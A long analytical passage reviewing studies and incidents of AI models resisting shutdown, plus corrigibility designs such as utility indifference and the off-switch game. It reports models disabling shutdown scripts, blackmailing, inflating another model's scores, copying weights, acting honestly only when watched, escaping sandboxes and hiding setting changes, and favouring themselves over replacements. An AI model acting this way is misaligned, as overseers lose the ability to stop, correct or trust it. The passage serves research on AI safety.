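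The last row of the table matches what the coffee robot would do, because it has no use for a disabled switch after the last cup. But the robot would ignore the clarified instructions unless it valued obeying them more than the cups it would lose by doing so. Gemini behaved more like an agent that had two goals, finishing the maths and doing as people asked, and was unsure which came first until the instructions were clarified.

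A commenter under the post thought this missed the interesting part. In the commenter's view, the model recognised that preventing shutdown would help it finish, but didn't consider that reason enough to override an explicit instruction. The commenter argued that developers can forbid particular behaviours in a prompt but can't list every harmful thing that might help with a task. One of the investigators replied that a model may want to prevent one shutdown because it would interrupt one task, without having any general tendency to preserve itself. The commenter answered that instrumental convergence requires only this kind of reasoning about a single task, and that a more capable model will apply it to more tasks.

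The investigator is right that the test gives no evidence of a general tendency. But that doesn't support the claim that AI is dangerous only if somebody builds it to seek power, because Gemini disabled a shutdown script to submit some maths answers, though nobody had given it a drive for power or survival. The harm was trivial, and the designers could prevent it with a better-worded message, which is the kind of repair LeCun expects engineers to make.

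Palisade's follow-up found that clearer wording reduces resistance to shutdown but doesn't eliminate it, and that Grok 4 resisted most, according to Mint's *Survival instinct?*. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own version of the test, and they worked less well than the prompts it had written, so wording explains some of the difference between the two groups' results. But Google DeepMind did not report any tests of Grok 4, and its success with three other models doesn't show how Grok 4 would have responded to its prompts. Palisade's researchers said that nobody has a robust explanation of why models sometimes resist.

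Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told The Guardian that he expects models to have a "survival drive" by default, because surviving is a step towards many other goals. Google DeepMind argued against a different kind of drive, in which survival is an end in itself. Its findings do not refute Adler's view, but they show that a clear instruction can outweigh such a drive in the models it tested.

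### Stop requests in the middle of recorded work

A maths quiz with a script called "shutdown" next to it is an unusual situation, so in *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) designed a test that could be applied to ordinary work. They cut off a recording of an agent doing a job, insert a request to stop, and give the result to a model as if the model had been doing the job itself. The model can then stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or ask for a check of the request's digital signature. Postponing, refusing or trying to go on working counts as disobeying.

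The recordings came from three sources. SWE-bench Verified contains bugs to fix in real software projects, Terminal-Bench 2 contains tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, and SWE-chat contains sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. Biyani and colleagues took 50 tasks or sessions from each source and inserted each of six requests at ten points in every recording. They tested seven models this way, for a total of 63,000 tests.

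Models disobeyed in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Three Chinese models accounted for most of the disobedience. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen 3.8 27B disobeyed in 11.7% of tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 8.5% and Kimi K3 in 3.9%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each disobeyed in 1.1% or less, and these four never disobeyed on SWE-chat. Every model disobeyed at least once in the study, though Fable 5 did so in only about two in 9,000 tests.

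These rates are far below Palisade's, but the two studies measured different things. Palisade gave its models a warning and a script they could tamper with, while most of the requests here were direct orders to stop, and the models had an easy way to comply. The models tested here are also newer. We can't tell from this comparison how much better Grok 4.6 is than Grok 4 at accepting shutdown.

A low rate of disobedience also doesn't mean the model stopped in every other test. Some replies were empty or malformed, and Biyani and colleagues count these as neither obeying nor disobeying. Fable 5 never disobeyed on Terminal-Bench, but in 6.1% of tests it gave no valid order to stop. DeepSeek gave such replies in 20% of tests and clearly stopped in only 71.5%. These replies aren't resistance, but they are still a problem for an operator who needs an agent to stop at once.

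Biyani and colleagues point out a larger gap in the study. The test starts when the shutdown request arrives, so an agent that talked its operator out of sending one would get a perfect score. The test would also miss the coffee robot's best plan, which was to disable the switch before starting work. It covers only goals that people gave the agent for the task, so it can't show what a model would do to pursue an unwanted goal it had picked up in training.

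### Genuine and forged requests

In the two benchmark sets, the request to stop arrived with the output of the agent's own commands, where an attacker could also put one. Agents read web pages, files and emails written by strangers, and some contain false instructions, a trick known as *prompt injection*. An agent that obeys every message telling it to stop is easy to sabotage, but its owner would struggle to control it if it ignored them all.

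Suppose an agent thinks a request to stop is 90% likely to be genuine. It should stop unless wrongly abandoning the job would be more than nine times as bad as wrongly carrying on. If it thinks the request is only 50% likely to be genuine, it should carry on whenever wrongly abandoning the job is the worse mistake. An agent with no desire to keep running could therefore disobey a genuine request because it suspects a forgery.

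Biyani and colleagues tested this by running the benchmark tasks without any signature or trusted operator. They also planted a request to stop inside data that the agents read during Terminal-Bench tasks, such as spreadsheets and code files. The agents again had no way to verify the request. They gave each model 32 of these planted requests, and the right response was to continue the task.

| Model | Disobeyed genuine requests, no check | Disobeyed genuine requests, check available | Stopped for a planted request |
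|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 11.7% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 3.9% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 0.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 0.4% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 8.5% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 1.1% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.7% | 0.3% | 12 of 32 |

On Terminal-Bench without a check, the models that obeyed genuine requests most readily also tended to fall for planted ones. Gemini obeyed, or at least did not defy, 96% of the genuine requests, but it also stopped for 26 of the 32 planted ones. Fable 5 fell for only one planted request but disobeyed nearly a quarter of the genuine ones. DeepSeek was the exception, with fairly low rates of both mistakes. The pattern is only suggestive because the test covered just seven models, with 32 planted requests each.

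Fable 5's rate of disobedience fell from 23.0% to 0% when it could check who had sent the request. The most natural explanation is that it had been treating genuine requests as possible forgeries. In that case, most of what looked like resistance was a security precaution, and it would be a mistake to train it away without giving the model another way to recognise its operator. DeepSeek's rate rose from 6.7% to 8.5% with the check, but the margins of error overlap.

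Other models seem to have responded more to the claim that a request was signed than to the signature itself. When the models could check signatures, each request came with a line describing it as a signed order from the operator. GPT-5.6 Sol stopped in 99.7% of the Terminal-Bench tests but verified the signature in only 6.9%, so it might also stop for a forged request that claimed to be signed. Anyone who wants agents to be both obedient and hard to sabotage will probably have to make the check compulsory or put it outside the agent.

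A check doesn't help if the agent verifies the request and then carries on anyway. The study's percentages imply that this happened in about 300 of some 62,500 usable tests, or roughly 1 in 200. Suspicion about the request can't explain these cases, which made up 60.8% of the disobedient responses on SWE-chat.

### What the disobedient models wrote

Biyani and colleagues had another AI system sort the disobedient responses by the reason the model gave. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason was that the request looked suspicious (38.6%). Most of these responses came from Qwen, which rarely used the check in those cases. In another 22.0%, the model put its task first. On SWE-bench, 52.1% of the disobedient responses gave no reason at all. A stated reason may not be what caused the behaviour. When Kimi learned that it had used 95% of its budget and must stop, it treated the order as a reason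 to hurry, writing, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

Some of the disobedience probably came from models misunderstanding the commands. In 18.5% of the disobedient responses on SWE-chat that the system sorted, the model accepted that it should stop but chose the command for postponing a shutdown. For the plainest request, "Stop now, please", the share was 46.2%. Qwen's 18.2% disobedience rate for that request, the highest for any model and request on SWE-chat, is therefore probably less bad than it looks.

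Of the six requests, agents on all three sets disobeyed least when told that the team had cancelled the task and would not use their changes. The rates were 0.5%, 1.1% and 0.3%. This is what we would expect if the models reason as the coffee robot does, because an agent that wants to stay on only to finish its work gains nothing by continuing once the work is worthless. But the requests also differed in tone and length, so the result could have other causes.

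The agent's progress through its work had a less consistent effect. On SWE-bench, disobedience rose from 0.3% near the start of the recording to 1.2% near the end, while on SWE-chat it stayed roughly level. The coffee robot's motive to resist shutdown, by contrast, fades as fewer cups remain, because it earns something for every cup. A repair to a program is worth nothing until the agent submits it, so an agent that is nearly finished, and would probably succeed, has the most to lose from being stopped. Claims to be almost done did become more common towards the end on SWE-bench. On Terminal-Bench, disobedience peaked at 4.5% in the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end, largely because fewer responses put the task first or called it nearly finished. Fewer responses near the end also called the request suspicious.

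### Independent tests of DeepSeek's models

Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, ran an experiment close to Palisade's in October 2026 on a newer model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017. According to Rzeczpospolita, the model solved maths problems in a simulated Linux environment and received a warning that the next problem would start a script to end its session. It disabled the script in 39% of trials when the researchers gave only the warning, and in 2.56% when they also told it to allow the shutdown.

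The second figure matches one case in 39 trials, or two in 78, so the test may have been small. If it was one in 39, the true rate could be as high as 13%. Even so, the drop from 39% is large and consistent with what Palisade and Google DeepMind found in other models. The result matters in practice because few people giving an agent a job think to add that it must let them stop it.

Fangcun's tests went beyond the shutdown script. In one long task, DeepSeek's model stopped another AI agent's program to free memory, although the researchers had told it not to interfere with that program. This is a reason not to rely too much on clear instructions. In other tasks, the model changed settings to get round a restriction and then changed them back, so someone inspecting the computer afterwards might have noticed nothing. The researchers wrote that the model's "drive to finish the job can still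 override caution", as The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports. They also found it safer than DeepSeek's earlier V4 models in several respects, including obeying explicit instructions to allow shutdown. DeepSeek gave Fangcun no money or special access.

DeepSeek paid Concordia AI, a safety consultancy that is also in Beijing, to evaluate its larger model, V4 Pro. DeepSeek agreed not to change or block the findings, according to Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación*. Concordia found that V4 Pro had a limited ability to copy itself or deceive its developers, but that in some cases it resisted attempts to deactivate it. The August 2026 version was substantially safer than the April version.

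According to dnoticias.pt's *Modelo de inteligência artificial da DeepSeek resistiu a tentativas de desativação* (2026), Concordia warned that the improvements depend on safeguards that a skilled user can get round, and that most leading Chinese models are public, so anyone can download and modify them. The warning therefore matters more for DeepSeek than for most American companies. A developer's good results are weak evidence of how copies altered by other people will behave.

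### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. A model with this ability might accept shutdown in a test because it has learned what testers want to see, but act differently in real use. Fangcun said that DeepSeek's model often seemed to detect that it was being tested. dnoticias.pt also reports a study from Fudan University in Shanghai, which found that several leading Chinese and Western models can recognise safety tests.

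But a model won't always behave better when its reasoning treats a scenario as a possible test. In Google DeepMind's experiment, Gemini's written reasoning often raised the possibility that the shutdown warning was a trick and that the real puzzle was to finish the maths despite it. Google DeepMind used a model to classify this reasoning and had people check a sample. Among the trials in which Gemini did not comply, the reasoning considered whether the warning was part of the challenge in 33% of those with only the warning, and in 89% of those where the user had told Gemini in advance to comply. A model that treats the shutdown as a puzzle may resist more than it would in real use. Suspicion of a test could therefore make Palisade's high resistance rates too high, just as it could make low rates in other tests too low.

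Biyani and colleagues hoped that recordings of real work would be harder to recognise as tests. They had two other language models read the transcripts and estimate the probability that each came from a test. The estimates averaged 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench with the request to stop included, compared with 0.79 for SWE-chat. The same two models gave transcripts of real use an average of 0.81, so their average scores didn't distinguish the SWE-chat tests from real use.

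The request to stop was itself a strong clue. Before it appeared, the average for SWE-chat was only 0.43. The clue was weaker when the judges had seen more ordinary work before the request, so adding long stretches of real work there might make future tests more convincing.

Outside judges gave these scores, and the models under test may have noticed more or less than the judges did. If recognising a test always made models obey, they should have disobeyed more on SWE-chat than on the other two sets. Qwen and Kimi did disobey more there than on SWE-bench, but DeepSeek disobeyed less, and all three disobeyed less than on Terminal-Bench. The sets also used different software and scoring rules, so the comparison can't show how much recognising a test affects obedience.

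### From resistance in tests to catastrophe

Thorstad accepts that Palisade's study gives some support to the claim that leading models resist shutdown in some situations, and that future ones probably will too unless developers intervene. He objects to the further conclusion that future systems will probably resist shutdown when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. He gives four reasons, and the newer results affect each differently.

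One objection, that Palisade's was a single study of a single task, is now much weaker. Fangcun found similar behaviour in a model that Palisade had not tested, and Biyani and colleagues found disobedience across 150 tasks and sessions with six kinds of request. But these studies have not made the case for alarm correspondingly stronger, because the rates of such behaviour in realistic work were mostly a few per cent or less. The tasks also remain narrow. Apart from the maths, nearly all of this evidence comes from software work, and nobody has shown that it applies to an agent that negotiates contracts or runs a laboratory.

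Thorstad also argues that the problem lay largely with Grok 4, which already had a reputation for being unsafe. He says the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. This holds only for the tests in which the researchers told the models to allow shutdown. Without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about nine times in ten. In *ShutdownMod*, Grok 4.6 was one of the most obedient models, and the three Chinese models accounted for about 94% of the disobedience, so the behaviour isn't limited to Grok. Thorstad could fairly reply that four of the seven models hardly ever disobeyed when they could check the request, which suggests that careful developers can keep resistance rare.

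His third reason is that clearer instructions seem to remove the resistance, as they did for Google DeepMind. Fangcun's drop from 39% to 2.56% supports this claim. The roughly 300 cases in which a model verified an order to stop but didn't stop are evidence against it. However, an order to stop is not quite the same as an advance instruction that stopping takes priority over everything else, and Biyani and colleagues didn't test whether adding that instruction would have eliminated those cases.

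Thorstad recommends giving models a clear shutdown request and the reason for it. In *ShutdownMod*, whether giving a reason helped depended on the reason. Telling an agent that its task had been cancelled worked well. When agents were told that the company's systems were down and that they had to make way for the emergency response, they disobeyed 6.1% of the time on Terminal-Bench, compared with 1.7% after a plain request to stop. In 71% of those cases, the model treated the message as suspicious. An urgent story with an incident number sounds like fraud, but an operator facing a real emergency may send one.

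Thorstad's remaining reason still applies to the newer tests. No model in Palisade's study was about to cause a catastrophe or even significant harm, and neither was any model working on Fangcun's maths problems or in *ShutdownMod*, where the software blocked every task command before it could run. A model that delays a shutdown to submit a repaired program might stop at once if people told it that its work was killing someone, but it might not if it had been willing to do that work in the first place. Researchers can't cause a real catastrophe to find out, but they can give a model a fictional job in which someone gets hurt.

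## Tests with higher stakes, and incidents outside tests

The blackmail experiment that Boudry called ham-fisted comes from a 2025 study by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic. They tested sixteen models, including Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and designed the test so that a model could prevent its shutdown only by doing something harmful. *Existential Indifference* (Mao, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs.

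Few agents would face such a narrow choice. Zador argued in 2019 that a threatened robot nearly always has something better to do than attack, and Lynch and colleagues deliberately removed the better options. We can't tell from the 96% how often Claude would have chosen blackmail if it could have stopped the replacement by complaining to another manager. But it could have accepted the replacement in every run, and it hardly ever did.

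In March 2026, Google DeepMind published research on why models behave this way. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that the blackmail and similar results came largely from prompts stressing the importance of achieving the original goal. Without such language, the risk that a model would scheme to preserve itself fell to almost nothing. The team added that companies almost never write such prompts.

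This is some evidence about the model's motive. The coffee robot's reason to disable its switch also grows with the value of the job, whereas a model imitating a character who fears death should resist even if nobody has told it that its goal matters. Google DeepMind's finding therefore fits reasoning about the task somewhat better than it fits imitation, though a prompt that keeps stressing the goal may also lead the model to imitate a thriller. Either way, LeCun can point out that people can easily leave such language out. But a manager might well tell an assistant that a project is vital, and wouldn't expect this to make the assistant harder to replace.

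More recent Claude models do well on the original test, but this is reassuring only if their behavior would also be different elsewhere. Biyani and colleagues warn that published test scenarios can end up in training data, and this one is famous. Mao raises the possibility that a system has learned to act calm about being replaced while still secretly preferring to stay on. More runs of the same test can't rule that out. A better test would give the model a decision that could reveal this preference, in a setting where it has no obvious reason to hide it.

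### Judging an upgrade from both sides

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's recommendation changes with its own role. In the scenario, a company uses one AI system and could replace it with another that scores slightly better on standard tests. The model has to recommend keeping the old system or switching. It gets the question twice with identical scores, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement.

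A model that weighs the scores against the downsides of switching should give the same answer in both roles. The *self-preservation rate* is the share of scenarios where the model recommends keeping the old system when cast as the old one, and switching when cast as the new one. The researchers generated 1,000 scenarios with varied wording. The replacement was better by up to 5 percentage points on average, and by less than 2 in about half the scenarios.

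| Model | Self-preservation rate |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast (without reasoning) | 77.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 49.4% |
| GPT-5.1 Chat | 20.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% |

Of the 23 models tested, 13 had self-preservation rates above 40%. A model that chose at random between the two options each time would score 25%, but it would also make the opposite reversal, recommending against itself in both roles, 25% of the time. Migliarini and colleagues report that this was extremely rare, so random answers don't explain the high rates. General ability doesn't explain them either. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 both did well on a hard science test, yet one had three times the self-preservation rate of the other.

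The models also changed their arguments to suit their role. When cast as the system in use, they brought up switching costs and operational risks that the scenario didn't mention. When cast as the replacement, they dismissed those costs and called the same small improvement a critical advantage. They did this most when the two systems were nearly equal and either recommendation was easy to defend.

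To find out which role caused the inconsistency, the researchers also had models judge the scenarios as outsiders. The replacement's recommendations generally matched the outsider's, while in the models with the highest rates, the system in use often disagreed with both. This suggests that the problem is mainly resistance to being replaced. But with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the outsider mostly sided with the system in use when the improvement was small. Part of that model's rate therefore reflects the replacement promoting itself, which isn't self-preservation in the ordinary sense.

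Omohundro and Bostrom's instrumental argument doesn't predict these reversals, although Migliarini and colleagues present their test as a way to detect the self-preservation it predicts. A robot that wants coffee delivered, no matter who delivers it, would welcome a better replacement, and a model that wanted the best system for the company would give the same advice in both roles. Something else must explain the reversals. The model may prefer its own operation for its own sake, or it may argue for whichever side it is assigned, as a sales representative would. The self-preservation rate can't show which explanation is right, and the researchers accept that it doesn't measure motives.

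The prompt's wording made a large difference. The researchers tried several additions to the prompt on two versions of Qwen3-30B, one of which reasons at length before answering.

| Addition to the prompt | Standard version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| The other system is a competitor | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The new system is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
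| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% |
| Put the company's interests above your own | 48.3% | 27.4% |
| Accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

When the prompt told it to accept replacement, the standard version still reversed its advice in almost a third of scenarios, compared with only 3.2% for the reasoning version. The reasoning version's results should be treated with caution, because its rate with nothing added to the prompt varied by about 15 percentage points between runs, as large as several of the apparent effects. If the drop for a fine-tuned successor is real, it fits Bostrom's view that an agent cares more about its goals surviving than about its own body or software, but it also fits a model acting like a loyal company spokesman.

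More reasoning reduced the bias in other models too. The rate for gpt-oss-20b fell from 69.8% at its lowest reasoning setting to 37.9% at its highest. Reasoning may help a model separate the scores from its role, or it may help the model work out what the testers want. Migliarini and colleagues found signs of the second in some of the written reasoning.

They then made the old system a security risk that was more likely to write malicious code. The rates for six models ranged from 31% to 78%, three higher than in the ordinary test and three lower. Thorstad had objected that we learn little about dangerous cases from tests in which nothing bad happens. Here keeping the old system carried a more serious risk, and the bias persisted. But the models were only giving advice about an imaginary company, which is a long way from causing a catastrophe.

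A low rate isn't always a sign of good judgement either. When the researchers used real benchmark results and the models' real names, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to its replacement in 51% to 100% of trials, depending on the challenger, even when the challenger had lower reported scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted Google's own Gemini 3 Pro 89% of the time but Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27% of the time. Accepting a weaker replacement is the safer error if the concern is whether AI can be switched off, but a company that followed Claude's advice could end up with a worse system.

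### Protecting another model

Potter and colleagues (2026) tested what AI models do when another model faces shutdown. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, they report that all eight models sometimes acted to protect the other model, although nobody had told them to.

The experiments were set at a fictional company called OpenBrain. The model had to grade another AI system's work, or manage a server holding that system's *weights*, the internal numbers that training adjusts. If it did the job honestly, the other system would be shut down or deleted. The model learned from company documents how well the two had worked together.

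The models protected the other system by raising its marks above the shutdown threshold, changing settings to disable the shutdown, or copying its weights to another server. Some also behaved honestly when people seemed to be watching but protected the other system when nobody seemed to be. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown in 99.7% of trials when its past interactions with the other system had been good. Gemini 3 Pro copied the weights in up to 97% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused the task openly, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that the other system deserved an appeal.

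These are the highest figures from particular set-ups, and they may not be stable. Other researchers repeated parts of the study on five of the models and confirmed that models protect a cooperative partner more. But their rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original rates by more than 20 percentage points, and Potter's team also got different results when it reran that model. The general pattern is therefore better supported than the 99.7% figure.

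Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, told Kahn that her team doesn't know why the models do this. The prompts did not stress the importance of the assigned goal, so Google DeepMind's explanation of the earlier results doesn't apply directly. The models may be role-playing, or safety training may have given them too broad an idea of harm. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers also suggested "AI solidarity", or that models have picked up people's instinct to protect others.

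When the researchers repeating the study replaced the AI system with a human employee who would be fired for a low score, the models distorted the results about as often. This is some evidence against solidarity among machines, and looks more like leniency. In that case, developers could cause resistance to shutdown by teaching models to be kind, if the models extend that kindness to software.

Unlike the coffee robot's resistance, protecting the other system did nothing for the task the model had been given, and often defeated it. The experiment still counts against the claim that AI is dangerous only if it is built to seek power, but because the models acted on a goal that nobody had assigned, not because an ordinary assigned goal led to resistance.

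That goal then sometimes led to self-preservation. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when another model was present, compared with 1% when it was alone. Gemini 3 Flash wrote in its reasoning that the other model would lose its partner if Flash were shut down. If that reasoning reflects its actual motive, Flash treated staying on as a way to look after the other model.

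The set-up was fictional, but Potter and colleagues repeated the file-management tests in two programs that companies use to run agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently copied the other model's weights. This matters for companies that have AI agents supervise other agents. It is also a problem for LeCun's suggestion that people could build a second AI to neutralise a bad one, since the second AI might protect the first. Developers would have to test for this rather than assume that two separate systems will check each other.

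### Agents with no job to finish

Thilo Hagendorff of the University of Stuttgart and colleagues there and at Oxford removed the unfinished task. etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), which draws on a report by Golem.de, describes their test of 17 models in groups of agents. The researchers told the agents only to explore their environment, where they could discover that one of them would be shut down. Agents sabotaged another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of runs, compared with 8.4% in control runs.

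Google DeepMind blamed unclear priorities for Gemini's resistance in the maths test, but they can't explain the behaviour here, because the agents had no work to finish. Role-play remains a plausible explanation. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Stuttgarter Forscher Thilo Hagendorff entdeckt* (2026) reports that the agents used emotional language and spoke of murder, which is how people in stories talk about switching off a thinking machine.

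The rate varied considerably with the circumstances. Agents intervened more often when there were more of them and when the shutdown seemed more final. They intervened less when the agent facing shutdown was a stranger, when the researchers forbade interference, or when shutdown seemed routine in that setting. Sabotage almost stopped when the agents had a task unrelated to the shutdown.

The last result suggests that the motive was weak. A coffee robot with 81.1 cups to gain wouldn't ignore its switch just because somebody asked it to sort some files. But an agent told only to look around may focus on a shutdown script because it's the most interesting thing there. Most agents at work have another task, so the 38.3% probably overstates what would happen in an ordinary office.

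But the sabotage increased again when the agents' task itself triggered the shutdown. An agent whose job is to switch off faulty systems is in this situation, which is where an operator can least tolerate sabotage. Presenting shutdowns as routine is an easy precaution, but an agent may be able to tell that an emergency shutdown isn't routine.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Critics can object that researchers scripted the scenarios in all these experiments, but that objection doesn't apply to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to stay inside sandboxes, broke into the company's systems.

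The agents had built a message board without authorisation, and they broke rules to help one another. The models in Potter's experiments similarly protected each other, though helping another agent isn't the same as saving it from shutdown.

The instrumental argument offers one possible explanation. An agent trying to do well at its task may find another company's files or another agent's help useful, and it could seek them without hating Hugging Face or wanting power.

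But the agents may also have been copying the way people help their colleagues, or repeating habits that had earned reward in training. We can't tell which from the attack alone, and all three explanations could be partly true.

Low rates in tests of single agents are much less reassuring about a large group. Even Google DeepMind's perfect score couldn't rule out a 0.3% chance that an agent would try something forbidden. If each of 1,000 independent agents had that chance, the probability that at least one would try is 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. Agents that share a message board aren't independent, and one that finds a way to do something forbidden can tell the rest.

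### A model that prepared for its own shutdown

According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI disclosed another case in October 2026. A model working as a researcher's assistant learned from messages in Slack, a workplace chat program, that its instance might be shut down because of an upgrade. It wrote in its reasoning log that the situation was critical, and it considered setting up a job outside its own environment that could restart it or send an alert. It took into account that the researcher wanted an agent that was always running.

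The model decided against the restart job. It saved handover notes and sent the researcher a private message about the coming interruption. It then asked for a missing access key and, after receiving it, updated its settings and moved itself to the new environment.

This model had an ordinary job, with no scripted drama and no affair to exploit, and it apparently thought of arranging its own restart because the job required it to keep running. That is the first half of the argument that Olds put to LeCun. The second half is that the system will then resist, but this model didn't. It found a way to protect the work that left the decision with a person.

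Marcus Williams, the OpenAI researcher who reported the case, doesn't yet regard it as misalignment, meaning a conflict between the model's goals and what its developers expect. But he thinks a model's planning for its own shutdown could make other incidents worse. That seems fair, because a model that has already thought about how to restart itself has less to work out if it later has a bad reason to do so. However, this is a single case selected by OpenAI, and we don't know how many other models had the same idea or whether any acted on it.

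### LeCun's reading and the alternative

LeCun blames leaky sandboxes, saying the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do". He also thinks that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*. On this view, the Hugging Face attack is evidence about how well OpenAI secured its sandboxes, but not about the motives of AI systems.

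LeCun is right that a secure enclosure would have protected Hugging Face, whatever the agents' goals were. It is less clear that the agents were doing what OpenAI had asked. OpenAI wanted them to carry out their task, but also to stay in their sandboxes and leave other companies alone. LeCun's description may be accurate if "what they've been asked to do" means only the task, but then it also fits the coffee robot.

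His description fits another incident less well. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI had instructed an experimental model built for long tasks to publish its results only in Slack. The model got around the limits of its sandbox and opened a public request on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Even if the sandbox was weak, the model also didn't follow its instruction. OpenAI suspended its staff's limited access to the model. Before restoring access, the company added monitoring and trained the model further to follow instructions, so it didn't treat the sandbox as the only fault.

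OpenAI also disclosed that during an evaluation, an internal research model had gained access to a chip-design server, and that during training, another model had copied source code from a protected environment. Nobody outside the company has checked these accounts. They are further examples of agents going where they weren't supposed to while working on something else, and as far as we know, nobody built any of these agents to seek power.

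The alternative reading is that these incidents may be early examples of harm without a built-in drive to seek power, in which an agent with an ordinary objective finds that a forbidden step would help and takes it. If so, fixing one sandbox will often just lead capable agents to look for the next gap, whereas if LeCun is right, incidents should become rare as companies learn to build better sandboxes. Both readings could be true, and the events of 2026 aren't enough to choose between them, because companies were improving their agents and their safeguards at the same time.

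The incidents support Russell's account of how unwanted behaviour can arise more than his view on whether people could stop it. As far as we know, no agent in these cases defeated a real attempt to shut it down, and the assistant in the restart case left the decision to a researcher.

LeCun's complaint about cybersecurity is also a reason to worry about future agents. If the labs are as careless as he believes, the incidents were "totally preventable" in the sense that someone more careful could have prevented them. But the same labs will have to contain the next agents, which will be better at finding gaps in security.

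## Designing a system that accepts being switched off

Companies would depend less on their sandboxes if their agents had no reason to get past them. Researchers use the word *corrigible* for an AI system that goes along with whatever its creators consider a correction, even though a rational agent would normally have reasons to resist. The definition comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*. As Thorstad summarises their account, a corrigible agent

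1. tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off,
2. does not try to manipulate or deceive them,
3. tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, if they break, and
4. preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as it changes.

A system that accepts being switched off must do more than stop on command. An agent could stop immediately but leave its helper programs, or subagents, running. *Human Control* (2023) accounts for this by modeling the agent's decision to obey separately from the shutdown itself, which happens only when the system and all its subagents have stopped.

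When the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced the 2015 paper in *New paper* (2014), it acknowledged that nobody had yet found a proposal that demonstrably met all these requirements. Two simple ideas come close enough to show what makes the problem difficult.

### Paying for shutdown, and indifference to it

Suppose the owner of the coffee robot decides only once, before the first of 100 cups, whether to switch it off. If switched off, the robot would make none of them, so it has a reason to disable the switch. A designer could reward the robot for being off, but the reward can be too small or too large. With a reward worth 50 cups, the robot still does better by running, while with one worth 150, it does better by pressing the switch itself or alarming its owner until he presses it.

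An agent that gets too large a reward for being switched off is safe in one sense but useless. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) calls an earlier design of this kind "suicidal" because it will try to shut down immediately if it can.

Goldstein and Robinson (2024) nevertheless defend this approach in *Shutdown-seeking AI*. Developers would give an AI system the final goal of shutting itself down and make useful work the way to reach that goal. If the system learned how to escape human control, it would use that ability to reach its own off button, so the escape would act as a tripwire. Soares and colleagues had objected that such a system would have an incentive to manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is not so serious. They have a point, because a system that aims to be switched off is at least easy to satisfy.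 But threatening people is often easier than doing a month of work, and the threat works only if people believe the system would carry it out.

A payment worth exactly 100 cups would leave the robot indifferent to being switched off. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system at the slightest hint of defection. A very intelligent system would take control of the explosives or the person, so he asks the reader to imagine one that is indifferent to being destroyed. In a later version, he adds a correcting term to the agent's objective so that shutting down is always worth as much as carrying on. For the coffee robot, the payment would have to fall as the work got done, to 40 cups when 40 remained.

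Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists three goals for such a scheme: the system should not want to prevent people from pressing the switch, should not want to cause them to press it, and should want to preserve the switch. Indifference achieves the first two but gives the robot no reason to look after the switch. Suppose a wire in the switch has come loose, and mending it would take as long as making one cup. The robot expects 100 whether it stays on or is switched off, so if it mended the wire it would make one cup fewer and gain nothing. It would even cut the wire if the wire were slightly in its way.

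### The off-switch game

Russell and three co-authors looked for a way to give a robot a positive reason to keep its off switch. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), the robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

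Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to the human, and the robot can't tell which. Acting without asking is worth 1 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the human always judges correctly, she allows the action when it is worth +10 and switches the robot off when it is worth −8, so letting her decide is worth 5 on average, 4 more than acting without asking.

If she misjudges the action with probability e, waiting is worth 5 − 9e, because she sometimes stops a good action and sometimes allows a bad one. This is better than acting without asking as long as e is below 4/9, or about 0.44, so the robot will still defer to her if she is wrong two times in five.

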